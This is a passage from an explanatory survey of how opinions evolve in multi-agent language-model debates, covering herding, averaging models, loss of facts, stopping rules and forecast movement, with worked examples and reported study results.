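where *h* is the model's own leaning towards A and β is the pull of the majority.

With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, the next agent in an evenly split group chooses A with a probability of 60%, and the group will usually end up supporting A. If only 5 of the 50 agents start with A, the probability is 6%. The tipping point is near 20 agents for A and 30 for B. A group that starts with far fewer than 20 agents supporting A will typically settle with about 48 supporting B and can stay there for a very long time, even though every agent individually leans towards A.

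For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, a group of Gemma 3 27B agents could get trapped in the opinion it did not favour. In one case, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported that opinion to a group of 50, and later removed them. The original 50 kept the new opinion. For other pairs, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, the group returned to the opinion it favoured. An overseer can detect a trap by restarting the group from an even split, but not by watching the steady majority for longer.

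### Whether more capable models herd less

In the song experiment, models that don't reason step by step before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a general capability index diverged less. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, the latter just short of statistical significance. These correlations can't separate the effect of capability from those of size, training or step-by-step reasoning.

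By contrast, the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that larger models strengthen cascades. Four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, judged 5,760 invented credit applications in sequence, and each agent saw the decisions and reasons of those before it. With a model of 3 billion parameters, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1% of errors.

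High agreement alone doesn't show herding. Four copies of a model that independently make the same mistake will agree completely and correct nothing. Hashemi and colleagues compare choices made under influence with the same model's independent choices, but Bajaj and colleagues report no such baseline for agreement. They also don't define error correction, so it's unclear which errors the agents had a chance to correct.

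The paper's results on agent order are better evidence of influence. With Llama 3.1 70B, approval rates ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% depending on which roles came first. At least a fifth of the applications must therefore have received different verdicts in different orders, although the agents nearly always agreed within each order. So larger models did defer to earlier agents, but the 3-billion-parameter model's approval rates varied much more, from 36.4% to 95.4%. By this measure, the larger model's verdicts depended less on order, which fits the trend in the song experiment and contradicts the paper's claim that sensitivity to order does not shrink with scale.

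The tasks also differ. Agents in the credit experiment read earlier agents' reasons, and larger models may write more persuasive ones. That experiment used no reasoning models. De Marzo and colleagues also report that more capable models follow majorities more closely, but they turned step-by-step reasoning off or set it to a minimum. Their result and that of the song experiment could both be right if larger models read a majority more accurately and reasoning gives them grounds to resist it.

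Other comparisons show no simple trend with model size. Cho and colleagues found similar switching rates in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano, and a lower rate in GPT-4.1-mini. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three identical agents discuss a logic puzzle. Larger Qwen3 models were better at keeping right answers. Agents that started right ended wrong 79% of the time at 4 billion parameters, 62% at 14 billion and 51% at 32 billion. But the 14-billion model was the best at correcting wrong answers, doing so 55% of the time, compared with 21% for the 4-billion model and 27% for the 32-billion model.

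Resisting influence is useful only if an agent can still learn from peers who are right. In a study of 23 models cited by Hashemi and colleagues, Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo found that most methods of making models resist wrong peers also made them less receptive to correct ones. Reasoning improved both resistance and receptiveness on questions whose answers a model could derive, but the trade-off remained on a test of difficult science questions and another of factual recall. An agent that can run the software and check a reported fault is therefore better placed to resist a mistaken majority than one that must rely on its memory of similar software.

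## Opinions read between rounds of deliberation

The overseer of a debate can take a reading after each round by averaging or tallying the agents' opinions. The agents have seen the most material by the last round, but whether the last reading deserves the most trust depends on how they use one another's opinions.

### When agents average one another's opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest model of this in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it can see, including its own:

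$$x_i(k+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k).$$

Here $x_i(k)$ is agent *i*'s opinion after round *k*, and $w_{ij}$ is the fixed weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose three agents estimate the probability that a software change is safe. The central agent gives half its weight to its own estimate and a quarter to each of the others. The other two can't see each other's estimates, and each splits its weight evenly between its own estimate and the central agent's.

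| | Central agent | Second agent | Third agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Round 1 | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Round 2 | 60% | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Round 3 | 60% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 60% |
| Limit value | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The average moves from 50% to 60% in the first round and stays there. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions falls from 80 points to 20, then halves every round.

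The agents learned nothing new about the software while their average moved from 50% to 60%. The limit value gives the central agent's first opinion a weight of one half and the others a quarter each, because both of the others listen to the central agent and not to each other. If the three first opinions were equally reliable and had independent errors, their plain average of 50% was the best estimate. Its error variance is 1/3 of a single agent's, compared with 3/8 for the 60% they later agree on. Larger groups lose more accuracy. With twenty agents around the central one, the central agent still gets half the weight, and the value all 21 agree on is only about as accurate as the average of four independent opinions.

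If the central agent's error variance had been half that of the others, 60% would have been the correct combined estimate from the three opinions. The overseer therefore needs to know which agents were well informed at the start, and can't learn this from the readings.

Averaging also can't add up evidence. Two agents at 80% who have read independent trials will stay at 80% under DeGroot's rule, although their pooled information supports 91%.

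Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the model to stubborn agents, who keep some weight on their first opinion:

$$x_i(k+1)=\lambda\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k)+(1-\lambda)\,x_i(0).$$

With λ = 1/2, the three agents settle at 75%, 58% and 32%, an average of 55%. They still disagree, but more rounds would not bring them closer together.

In the simulated dialogues of *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 agents followed DeGroot's rule almost perfectly and Qwen2.5 agents followed both rules fairly well, but Mistral Large agents fitted poorly. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a bias to the equations, which pulls on opinions independently of anyone's initial opinion.

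One source of bias is that agents exchange opinions in words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that every model tested distorted opinions in transmission. For example, GPT models exaggerated them in both directions, while Llama shifted them all downwards. Suppose each agent in the example reads the others' opinions as 2 points lower than they are. Under DeGroot's rule, the average falls by 1 point a round, or 20 points in twenty rounds. Under the stubborn rule with λ = 1/2, the total shift never exceeds 1 point. Likewise, in the paper's twenty-round simulations, groups that only averaged could end in a confidently wrong consensus, while groups anchored to their first opinions moved much less.

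### Why a round of debate may not help

In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and its probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights, then draws its answer from those probabilities.) After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer, including itself.

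Let *p* be an agent's probability of giving the correct answer, *A* its total weight and *n* the number of answers it sees. If the agents it sees are right with the same average probability *p*, then on average *np* of their answers are right, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{new }p]=\frac{Ap+np}{A+n}=p.$$

Belief in the correct answer is therefore a martingale. On average, a round of debate neither raises nor lowers it.

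This result differs from the rule that a rational forecast shouldn't drift. Agents who learn something about the truth will, on average, come to believe more strongly in the correct answer. In the earlier example of the software trial, the average forecast for the changes that were in fact safe rose from 62% to about 74%. Agents in the model don't become more confident in the correct answer on average, because they treat their peers' answers as samples of what agents tend to say, and never as evidence about the question. The model also leaves out the reasons that peers give, so the theorem shows that counting answers doesn't help but leaves open whether arguments do.

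The condition on the agents' beliefs holds if the agents are all copies of one model and see all the answers, but it can fail if they see only some. In one of the paper's examples, three agents stand in a line, and only the one at one end answers correctly at first. Their beliefs in the correct answer become 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle agent, at 40%, now sees answers that are correct 38% of the time on average, so its belief should fall slightly.

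### How equally accurate agents make a worse majority

Even if each agent stays equally accurate, the majority can become less accurate, because agents who influence one another stop being independent. Take Pólya's urn, in which every ball drawn goes back with a copy, and start it with three right balls and two wrong ones. Seen from the start, every draw has a 60% chance of being right, but the long-run share of right balls, *x*, differs from run to run, with density $12x^2(1-x)$. The probability that right balls end up in the majority is

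$$\int_{1/2}^{1}12x^2(1-x)\,dx=\frac{11}{16}\approx 0.69.$$

A majority of 25 independent votes, each with a 60% chance of being right, is right with probability 0.85. But any two draws from the urn have a correlation of 1/6, so 25 draws count as only five independent votes under the formula for effective sample size, and no number of draws can count as more than six.

The same thing happens in the debate model. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. A vote on their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 66.7% of the time. How far the vote's accuracy falls depends on how easily the agents change their minds.

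Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy when every agent saw all the others' answers.

| | One agent alone | Vote on first answers | Vote after 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

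For both models, the agents' vote was most accurate before they saw each other's answers. Nearly all of Qwen's loss in accuracy came from two math benchmarks. After five rounds of debate, its accuracy had fallen from 99% to 67% on arithmetic and from 94% to 83% on GSM8K, while its average on the other five benchmarks fell only from 69.1% to 68.6%. Llama's losses were spread across more benchmarks.

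The evidence for the martingale is mixed. The researchers plotted the agents' average individual accuracy over five rounds and found it essentially flat. This holds for most benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. The plot also seems to begin after the first exchange of answers. Single Qwen agents scored 81% on arithmetic and 87% on GSM8K, while the debating agents scored 54% and 77% in the first plotted round. On these benchmarks, the agents probably became less accurate individually as well as less independent. In a more direct test, the researchers reran the next round of a formal-logic debate five times from the same point. The agents' average accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 points, close to the zero that the theorem predicts.

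The method used to extract answers for scoring can reverse the comparison between the vote and debate. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put their final answer in a fixed format, the vote beat a two-round debate on GSM8K by 94% to 89%. When they used an earlier study's extraction method instead, debate appeared to win by 75% to 67%, because the program missed many correct answers.

### Stronger models and better controls

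Tests on more capable models show smaller differences. With three GPT-4 agents, Choi and colleagues found that up to three rounds of debate changed accuracy by less than 2 points on each of four benchmarks. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) compared a single vote with five rounds of debate at what it calls frontier-model strength. On MMLU, the vote scored 94.4% and debate scored 93.8%. Both scored 99.0% on GSM8K. With about 200 questions per benchmark and so little room for improvement, the test could have missed a real benefit or harm of several points. Benchmarks this easy also can't show whether debate helps strong models on harder questions.

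A debating agent also gets more time to think than one that answers once. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, controlled for this by having the same agents reconsider their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing their peers' responses. They tested three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Debate improved on the initial majority vote by about 1 percentage point for two models and by less for the third, an inconclusive result. Unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after agents reconsidered alone.

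In longer debates, three agents came to count as roughly one independent voter. A unanimous verdict late in such a debate therefore provides little more evidence than one agent's opinion. Agents that reflected alone stayed considerably more independent.

The reasons agents give for changing their minds may not explain the change. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When a Qwen3.5-9B agent went on to change its answer, this early answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% during solitary reflection. Much of the reasoning that followed seems to have justified a choice the agent had already made. The peers' reasoning still mattered, since it generally had more influence than their answers alone.

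### Confidence, diversity and criticism

Debate can raise expected accuracy, which a martingale leaves unchanged, if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the neutrality theorem with theoretical work concluding that debate can help, on the assumption that at least one agent starts with the correct answer. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which agents never abandoned a correct answer. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83%, compared with 77% for the initial vote. But this method requires knowing the answers in advance. A practical substitute, in which agents keep any answer that matches the previous round's majority, reached 75%, which is better than ordinary debate but still worse than the initial vote.

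Zhu and colleagues add a confidence score to each answer and give confident answers more weight. If three of five answers are right, and each right answer has a confidence of 8 and each wrong one a confidence of 5, the right answer receives 24 of the 34 new units of weight, or 71% instead of 60%. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the correct answer rises on average if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If agents were more confident when wrong, the same rule would move them away from the correct answer.

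Language models often express too much confidence, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence more accurately and to use other agents' confidence scores. They also started debates from more varied answers by sampling ten and choosing the five that differed most from one another. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91%.

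With both changes, Qwen averaged 75.1% over eight sets of questions, compared with 72.6% for a majority vote and 69.1% for ordinary debate. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 70.6%, 68.1% and 66.5%. The comparison with voting isn't entirely fair, because the confidence training also rewarded correct answers and used some of the same benchmarks, while the voting models had no extra training. A version with the same varied start, but trained to choose the best answer without using confidence, averaged 73.1% for Qwen and 69.3% for Llama. The confidence scores therefore seem to have added between 1 and 2 points.

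The evidence for natural diversity is weaker. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the diversity of initial answers and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Both correlations were statistically significant because the sample had more than 26,000 debates, but diversity explained less than 1% of the variance in gain.

Choosing answers for their variety also makes the initial tally useless as a measure of independent opinion. If eight of ten runs produce the answer "safe" and the program picks five answers that disagree as much as possible, the debate may open with three votes for "safe" and two for "unsafe". An overseer who wants an independent baseline should count all ten answers.

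Training agents to criticise could have a similar effect to confidence scores. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion to the counting model, and proves that belief in the correct answer rises if the critiques favour that answer by at least a fixed amount. As with confidence, the proof assumes that the agents can tell right answers from wrong ones better than a simple count would. For the software change, running the program would be a more reliable way to do this than rereading other agents' opinions.

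### Beliefs that climb past every starting opinion

Under either averaging rule, no opinion can rise above the highest starting opinion or fall below the lowest. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) tested this limit with a medical task in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. Three copies of a model read the same symptoms and gave probabilities for their top five diagnoses from a list of 42 diseases. The agents formed a ring. In each of five further rounds, every agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three models, for 90 runs in all.

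In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the agents all started near 60% belief in the correct diagnosis and rose to 93%. Under DeGroot's rule, agents who all start near 60% stay there, so an overseer relying on that rule would have taken the initial 60% as the group's settled judgment.

To explain such runs, Pokharel and Dantu add a *hidden anchor* to the averaging model, an opinion $b_i$ that agent *i* never states but keeps returning to. If *j* is the neighbour that agent *i* can see,

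$$x_i(k+1)=x_i(k)+\alpha\,[x_j(k)-x_i(k)]+\beta_i\,[b_i-x_i(k)].$$

The number α measures the neighbour's pull and $\beta_i$ the anchor's. If all three agents start at 60% and have an anchor of 93% with β = 0.34, roughly the average strength the researchers estimated, each agent's opinion moves to 71%, then 79%, then 84% over three rounds. The limit then depends on the anchor, an opinion that appears nowhere in the record.

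The anchor model fits the data better than averaging does, as expected, because it has more adjustable parameters. A harder test is to fit the model to two runs of a case and predict the third. The score below is 1 for perfect predictions of each round's change and 0 for always predicting the average change.

| | Runs rising over 10 points above every starting opinion | Score, DeGroot | Score, hidden anchor |
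|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.13 | −0.94 |

Only the Llama results clearly support a hidden anchor. For gpt-oss-20b, the anchor model predicts much worse than simple averaging, although neither predicts well. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result comes from one model, one task and ten cases, and that they inferred the anchor from the agents' answers rather than observing it inside the model.

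The measure of rising belief may also pick up random fluctuation. With a threshold of 2 points instead of 10, a later opinion exceeds every starting opinion in about 75% of runs for all three models. Noise alone could produce that rate. Each run has three starting opinions and fifteen later ones, so if all eighteen fluctuated randomly around one level, the highest would be a later one 83% of the time. The 10-point rises are harder to explain this way, though Llama's opinions also fluctuated more than the others'.

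Belief rose among Llama's agents, but their final average favoured the correct diagnosis in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models. All the agents had read the same symptoms, so they had no separate evidence to combine. They may have reasoned further, or taken agreement between copies of one model as confirmation.

Other evidence suggests that prior beliefs influence what models take from a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers gave AI judges either a well-founded or a mistaken belief and then showed them a debate. Across several arrangements with multiple judges, the debate moved both groups further towards what they already believed. Judges with well-founded beliefs became 4 to 8 points more accurate, and those with mistaken beliefs became 2 to 13 points less accurate.

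### Facts that drop out of the discussion

Agents can also converge while evidence drops out of their discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news issues. They used GPT-5 to break each background text into short facts and to mark as critical those whose omission could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, yes or no, and the agents then talked for three rounds. Human annotators agreed with about 77% of the labels for critical facts, so figures based on those labels are approximate.

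Before the discussion, the agents' statements together included essentially all the critical facts. The table gives the share of these facts that still appeared in at least one agent's message after the third round, when all agents could read one another's messages.

| | Moral dilemmas | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% | 72% |

GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the critical facts on news issues when they discussed them. They lost 19% when they rewrote their answers three times without seeing other agents' answers, so most of the loss in discussion came from the interaction.

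A fact that is missing from the latest messages may still have influenced the agents who read it earlier, but an overseer who reads only the final round will see fewer of the facts the agents started with. The remaining facts also tended to be more general than the lost ones. For example, one agent's report that the software failed under heavy load might be reduced to "some performance concerns". GPT-5 judged that the remaining facts would give a misleading picture of the original issue in 58% of news cases and 65% of moral dilemmas, up from about a third after the first round. Saving every agent's first statement would preserve the details in it.

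In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the arrangement, the agents' final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. Two random yes-or-no answers would match half the time, so the agreement is above chance but far from complete. This suggests that some discussions return to the answer the model already favoured, whichever answers the researchers had assigned. A company could ask the model the question once, without the discussion, and treat a group verdict that repeats its answer as weak additional evidence.

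Wan and colleagues also selected moral cases with a clear answer that a single model got right when it had the full text. After discussion, the group got 19% of them wrong. This figure probably overstates the harm of discussion, because the single model might also have got some of them wrong on a second attempt.

A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts on news issues, while a team of three GPT versions kept 36%. The researchers credit diversity, but the mixed team did about as well as expected from its members. Teams made up entirely of one of its three models kept 32%, 65% and 72%, an average of 56%. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their answers more varied but did little to preserve facts, so disagreement doesn't guarantee that agents are still discussing the evidence.

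### Agreement that depends on the instructions

How quickly agents agree can depend on a few lines in their prompts. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents how to regard one another while keeping the questions and the debate format the same. In one version, the prompt described agents as responding either very positively or very negatively to one another's opinions and proposals. Three open-weight models answered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and then revised their answers twice.

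When the agents initially disagreed on a question, they reached unanimity 34% of the time if prompted with negative relations and 77% of the time if prompted with positive ones. However, their unanimous answers were correct less often with positive relations, 58% of the time compared with 67%. Out of 100 initial disagreements, the positive prompt therefore produced about 45 correct agreements and 32 wrong ones, compared with 23 and 11 for the negative prompt.

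The positive prompt looks better when compared with the negative one than when compared with a prompt that doesn't mention relations. On factual questions, telling agents that their relations were positive made them less accurate than not mentioning relations in 10 of 12 comparisons, and telling them that their relations were neutral did so in all 12. A company that measures how reliable its agents' agreement is should therefore repeat the measurement whenever it changes how the prompt describes the other agents, even if the new wording seems harmless.

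On questions of opinion, agents may report agreement without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. The models included three from the GPT-5.6 family, more recent than those in most debate studies. When agents were told to seek common ground, between 71% and 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with between 10% and 19% when they were told to challenge the other's position. In every group, agents' final choices matched their first choices in more than 92% of comparisons.

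A count of replies that say "I agree" would therefore have mostly measured the tone Qian had requested. To learn what the agents currently think, the overseer should ask each agent for its own answer after every round and compare it with that agent's answer from before the debate.

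## What stability and movement over time reveal

Suppose the overseer asks each agent for its own answer after every round, and the average is 62% three times in a row. This doesn't mean the debate is finished, because the agents may still have messages to read or tests to run.

### A stable answer in unfinished reasoning

In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng studied the difference between a persistent answer and finished reasoning in a single model working on a single problem. They saved the model's whole chain of reasoning, then went back to points partway through, added a short request for a final answer (a *probe*), and recorded the reply. The probes couldn't affect the reasoning, because the model had already written it.

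On one competition problem, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 37 on ten probes in a row. A rule that stops after three matching probes would have returned 37 after 256 tokens. The full chain reached 46, the correct answer.

The same model produced 1,500 chains on a set of 500 problems. In 1,477 of them, at some point three probes in a row agreed without hedging words such as "wait". The answers they agreed on, which are the early answers mentioned before, were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the finished chains.

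A probe makes the model give an answer even when it hasn't reached one. To show this, the researchers probed the same points with two wordings. In the first tenth of a chain, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. If the model had already settled on a wrong answer, both wordings should have produced it. Two people also examined 134 cases from a preliminary run in which the probes had agreed on a wrong answer. The model had settled on that answer in only about a quarter of them.

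Requiring more matching probes helps, but it uses up the savings that make early stopping worthwhile.

| Probes in a row that must agree | Tokens saved | Stops on an answer the chain later abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 60% |
| 12 | 32% | 10.6% |
| 24 | 13% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 8% | 7.2% |

The answers that the chain later abandoned were usually wrong. With twelve probes, the rule stopped on 216 such answers. In 155 of these cases, stopping early prevented a correction, and in only 16 did it keep a right answer that the model would later have abandoned.

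Mo, Zhao and Geng then tested 3,520 rules based on agreement against three standards fixed in advance. The strictest on accuracy allowed a loss of 1 percentage point and required using 10% fewer tokens. The loosest allowed a loss of 3.5 points and required using 30% fewer. No rule met any of the standards, although the best came close to meeting the strictest when the researchers averaged over problems instead of giving each combination of model and benchmark equal weight.

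A rule called DEER met all three. It waits for a natural break in the reasoning, has the model try an answer, and stops if the model's confidence in that answer is high enough. At the most cautious setting that passed, it lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28% of tokens. Confidence also worked better than agreement when both were checked at the same points in the chain, so DEER's advantage doesn't come only from its timing. All of these results are for competition mathematics and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

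### From one chain to a group

Successive probes of one chain share most of their reasoning, so ten matching probes are much weaker evidence than ten independent votes. Agreement between successive rounds of a debate is weaker evidence for the same reason. Agents who misread a log in round two will probably carry the misreading into round three, so repeating their answer does not independently confirm it.

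Forced answers are less of a problem in a debate, because each agent normally finishes its reasoning before it replies, but they can return if the overseer polls agents in the middle of long tasks. An agent that has run five of its forty tests will still give a probability if asked. To check for a forced answer, the company can save the agent's state and ask the question in two wordings. If one wording gives 60% and the other 85%, the agent doesn't yet have a settled estimate, even if it has answered 60% to the first wording many times.

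In a group of agents, the overseer can also see some of the unfinished work. If tests are still running or some agents haven't read their messages, the overseer has reason to expect the aggregate judgment to change, even if it has been stable for several rounds.

### Rules for ending a debate

Under one rule in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), a debate ends at once if all agents agree. Otherwise, a judge model scores each agent's argument, and the debate ends if the same answer scores highest in rounds one and two. The paper hypothesises that this repeated result demonstrates correct reasoning. But a judge that consistently prefers one kind of argument would also pick the same answer twice.

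A group can also be stable without agreeing. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), twelve language models play a jury and vote after every twelve turns of discussion. If three votes in a row show no change, the program stops the discussion and records a hung jury. The paper treats this as genuine stagnation. It is better evidence of stagnation than running out of time would be, but an argument made during those thirty-six turns could still have changed a vote if the discussion had continued.

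*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) looks at the whole pattern of verdicts instead of only the leading one. After each round, its program fits a mixture of beta-binomial distributions to the judges' verdicts. It then compares successive rounds with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To save computation, it ends the debate when the rounds are similar enough. If such a distribution covers many questions at once, it can hide changes that cancel out. Ten software changes could go from "safe" to "unsafe" while ten others went the opposite way, and the distribution would look the same.

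*From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes stopping at consensus as a failure mode and uses *conformal prediction* instead. This method uses questions with known answers to decide which answers to keep on a list, so that the list includes the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In tests on three benchmarks with a 95% target, the lists included the correct answer 93.0% to 97.6% of the time, depending on the subject and the round.

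That guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a program that stops at the first round in which only one answer is left on the list. With four rounds, a wrong answer has four chances to be the only one left, so the guarantee limits the probability of stopping on a wrong answer to 20% instead of 5%. Repeated significance tests on a vote tally have the same problem.

### A sequential test for debates

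In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Andrea Morandi applies Wald's sequential test to debates. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the agents agree, from 0 to 1. The test uses estimates of how these scores are distributed when a debate has usefully converged and when it hasn't. It adds each score's log-likelihood ratio to a running total and stops the debate when the total goes above 2.94 or below −2.94, thresholds that correspond to error rates of 5%. In one worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate immediately. A score near 0.55 adds almost nothing, so the debate continues.

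The error rates come from simulation, and the theory behind them assumes that scores from different rounds are independent. In the simulations, the test needed about 2.4 rounds and reached the right conclusion 98% of the time. But Morandi chose the simulated distributions to produce a planned number of rounds, so these figures are not evidence about real debates.

In one simulated comparison, a rule that stopped when the score changed by no more than 0.05 between rounds was right 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. The score can hold steady whether it is low or high, so steadiness alone didn't show whether the agents had converged.

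Morandi also ran the test on real debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where convergence counted as "useful" if the models converged on the correct answer. On GSM8K, debates ended after 1.01 rounds on average and were right 97% of the time. Debates with a fixed five rounds were right 99% of the time but needed almost four times as many model calls. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

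On MMLU, the judge's scores averaged 0.95 for debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.93 for those that ended in a right one. Because the scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the program almost always continued to its limit of eight rounds. It therefore used twice as much compute as the fixed debate, though it did avoid treating agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Both sets of estimates came from only forty questions per benchmark. At these accuracy rates, forty MMLU questions would include two or three wrong answers, and forty GSM8K questions would probably include one at most. A company that wants to use this method needs many more debates that ended in wrong answers, which are hard to collect if its agents are usually right.

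### How failed debates look from outside

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. They found *premature consensus* in 1,913 (60%), in which agents converged too early or followed the majority without checking the answer. They found *oscillation* in 834 (26%), in which the group kept switching or splitting between answers. A debate could have both problems.

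Successful debates may also show early agreement, so these figures don't show how worried an overseer should be on seeing it. For comparison, the researchers examined 500 debates that ended correctly. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of these and in 71% of failed debates on similar tasks. Oscillation appeared in 14% of the correct debates and 29% of the failed ones.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the language model that labelled the debates was told the outcome of the failed ones but not of the successful ones. A fairer part of the study used 152 pairs of debates, each with one right and one wrong debate on the same question, and hid the outcomes from the labelling model. The model found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. So on a given question, an observer could infer very little from unchecked early agreement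 about whether the group was right.

The timing of the agents' agreement was more informative. In most of these experiments, agents answered independently in the first round, and the debate ended there if they all agreed. Debates that ended after one round produced the right answer about 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. Easier questions probably account for much of this gap, but the gap also fits the earlier finding that agreement is stronger evidence when the agents haven't yet influenced one another.

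Adding a supervising agent reduced the group's oscillation but had no clear effect on the overall failure rate. The agents' stated confidence didn't reliably indicate that a debate had reached the right answer. It rose by 5.5 points, to 93%, in debates that ended correctly and by 10.5 points, to 89%, in those that ended wrongly. DEER's success with one model's confidence in a trial answer therefore doesn't mean that an overseer can stop a debate when the agents say they are sure.

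### How much a rational forecast should move

The readings before the last one also contain information. A rational forecast shouldn't drift in a foreseeable direction, but it will move as evidence arrives. *From Drift to Coherence* calls a model's belief stable if its expected change is zero, so a belief that is stable in this sense can still swing widely.

Augenblick and Rabin showed that a rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A rational forecaster who changes their mind a lot should therefore, on average, end up much more certain.

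The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$,

$$\underbrace{(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2}_{\text{movement}}-\underbrace{\big[p_t(1-p_t)-p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\big]}_{\text{fall in uncertainty}}=(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1}).$$

A rational forecaster's expected next forecast equals the present one, so the right-hand side is zero on average. For example, the software trial from the start of this account moves the forecast from 62% to 80% with probability 0.70 and to 20% with probability 0.30, so expected movement is 0.70 × 0.18² + 0.30 × 0.42², or 0.0756. Uncertainty falls from 0.2356 to 0.16 either way, a drop of 0.0756 that matches the expected movement.

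### Why one path proves little

Suppose the agents' forecast goes from 50% to 80%, 30%, 70% and 40%. Movement is

$$0.3^2+0.5^2+0.4^2+0.3^2=0.59,$$

while uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. The agents have changed their minds four times and learned almost nothing.

A rational forecast can still move this much, because the equality holds only on average. A rational forecast that starts at 50% and continues until the answer is known has an expected total movement of 0.25. Movement can't be negative, so at most 42% of such forecasts can reach 0.59, because a larger share would push the average above 0.25. By the same argument, at most 5% can reach 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower this 5% cutoff to 2.69 and then 2.07 with more careful proofs, and their simulations suggest the true figure is about 1.31. To reach even 1.31, the agents' forecast would need about five more swings of the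 same average size.

No single path can fail the test by moving too little. A forecast might rise from 50% to 100% in fifty steps of one point. Its movement would be only 0.005, although uncertainty would fall by 0.25. But each step may have followed a check that would have sent the forecast to zero if it had failed. A rational forecaster in that position would follow this smooth path half the time and make a large drop to zero the other half.

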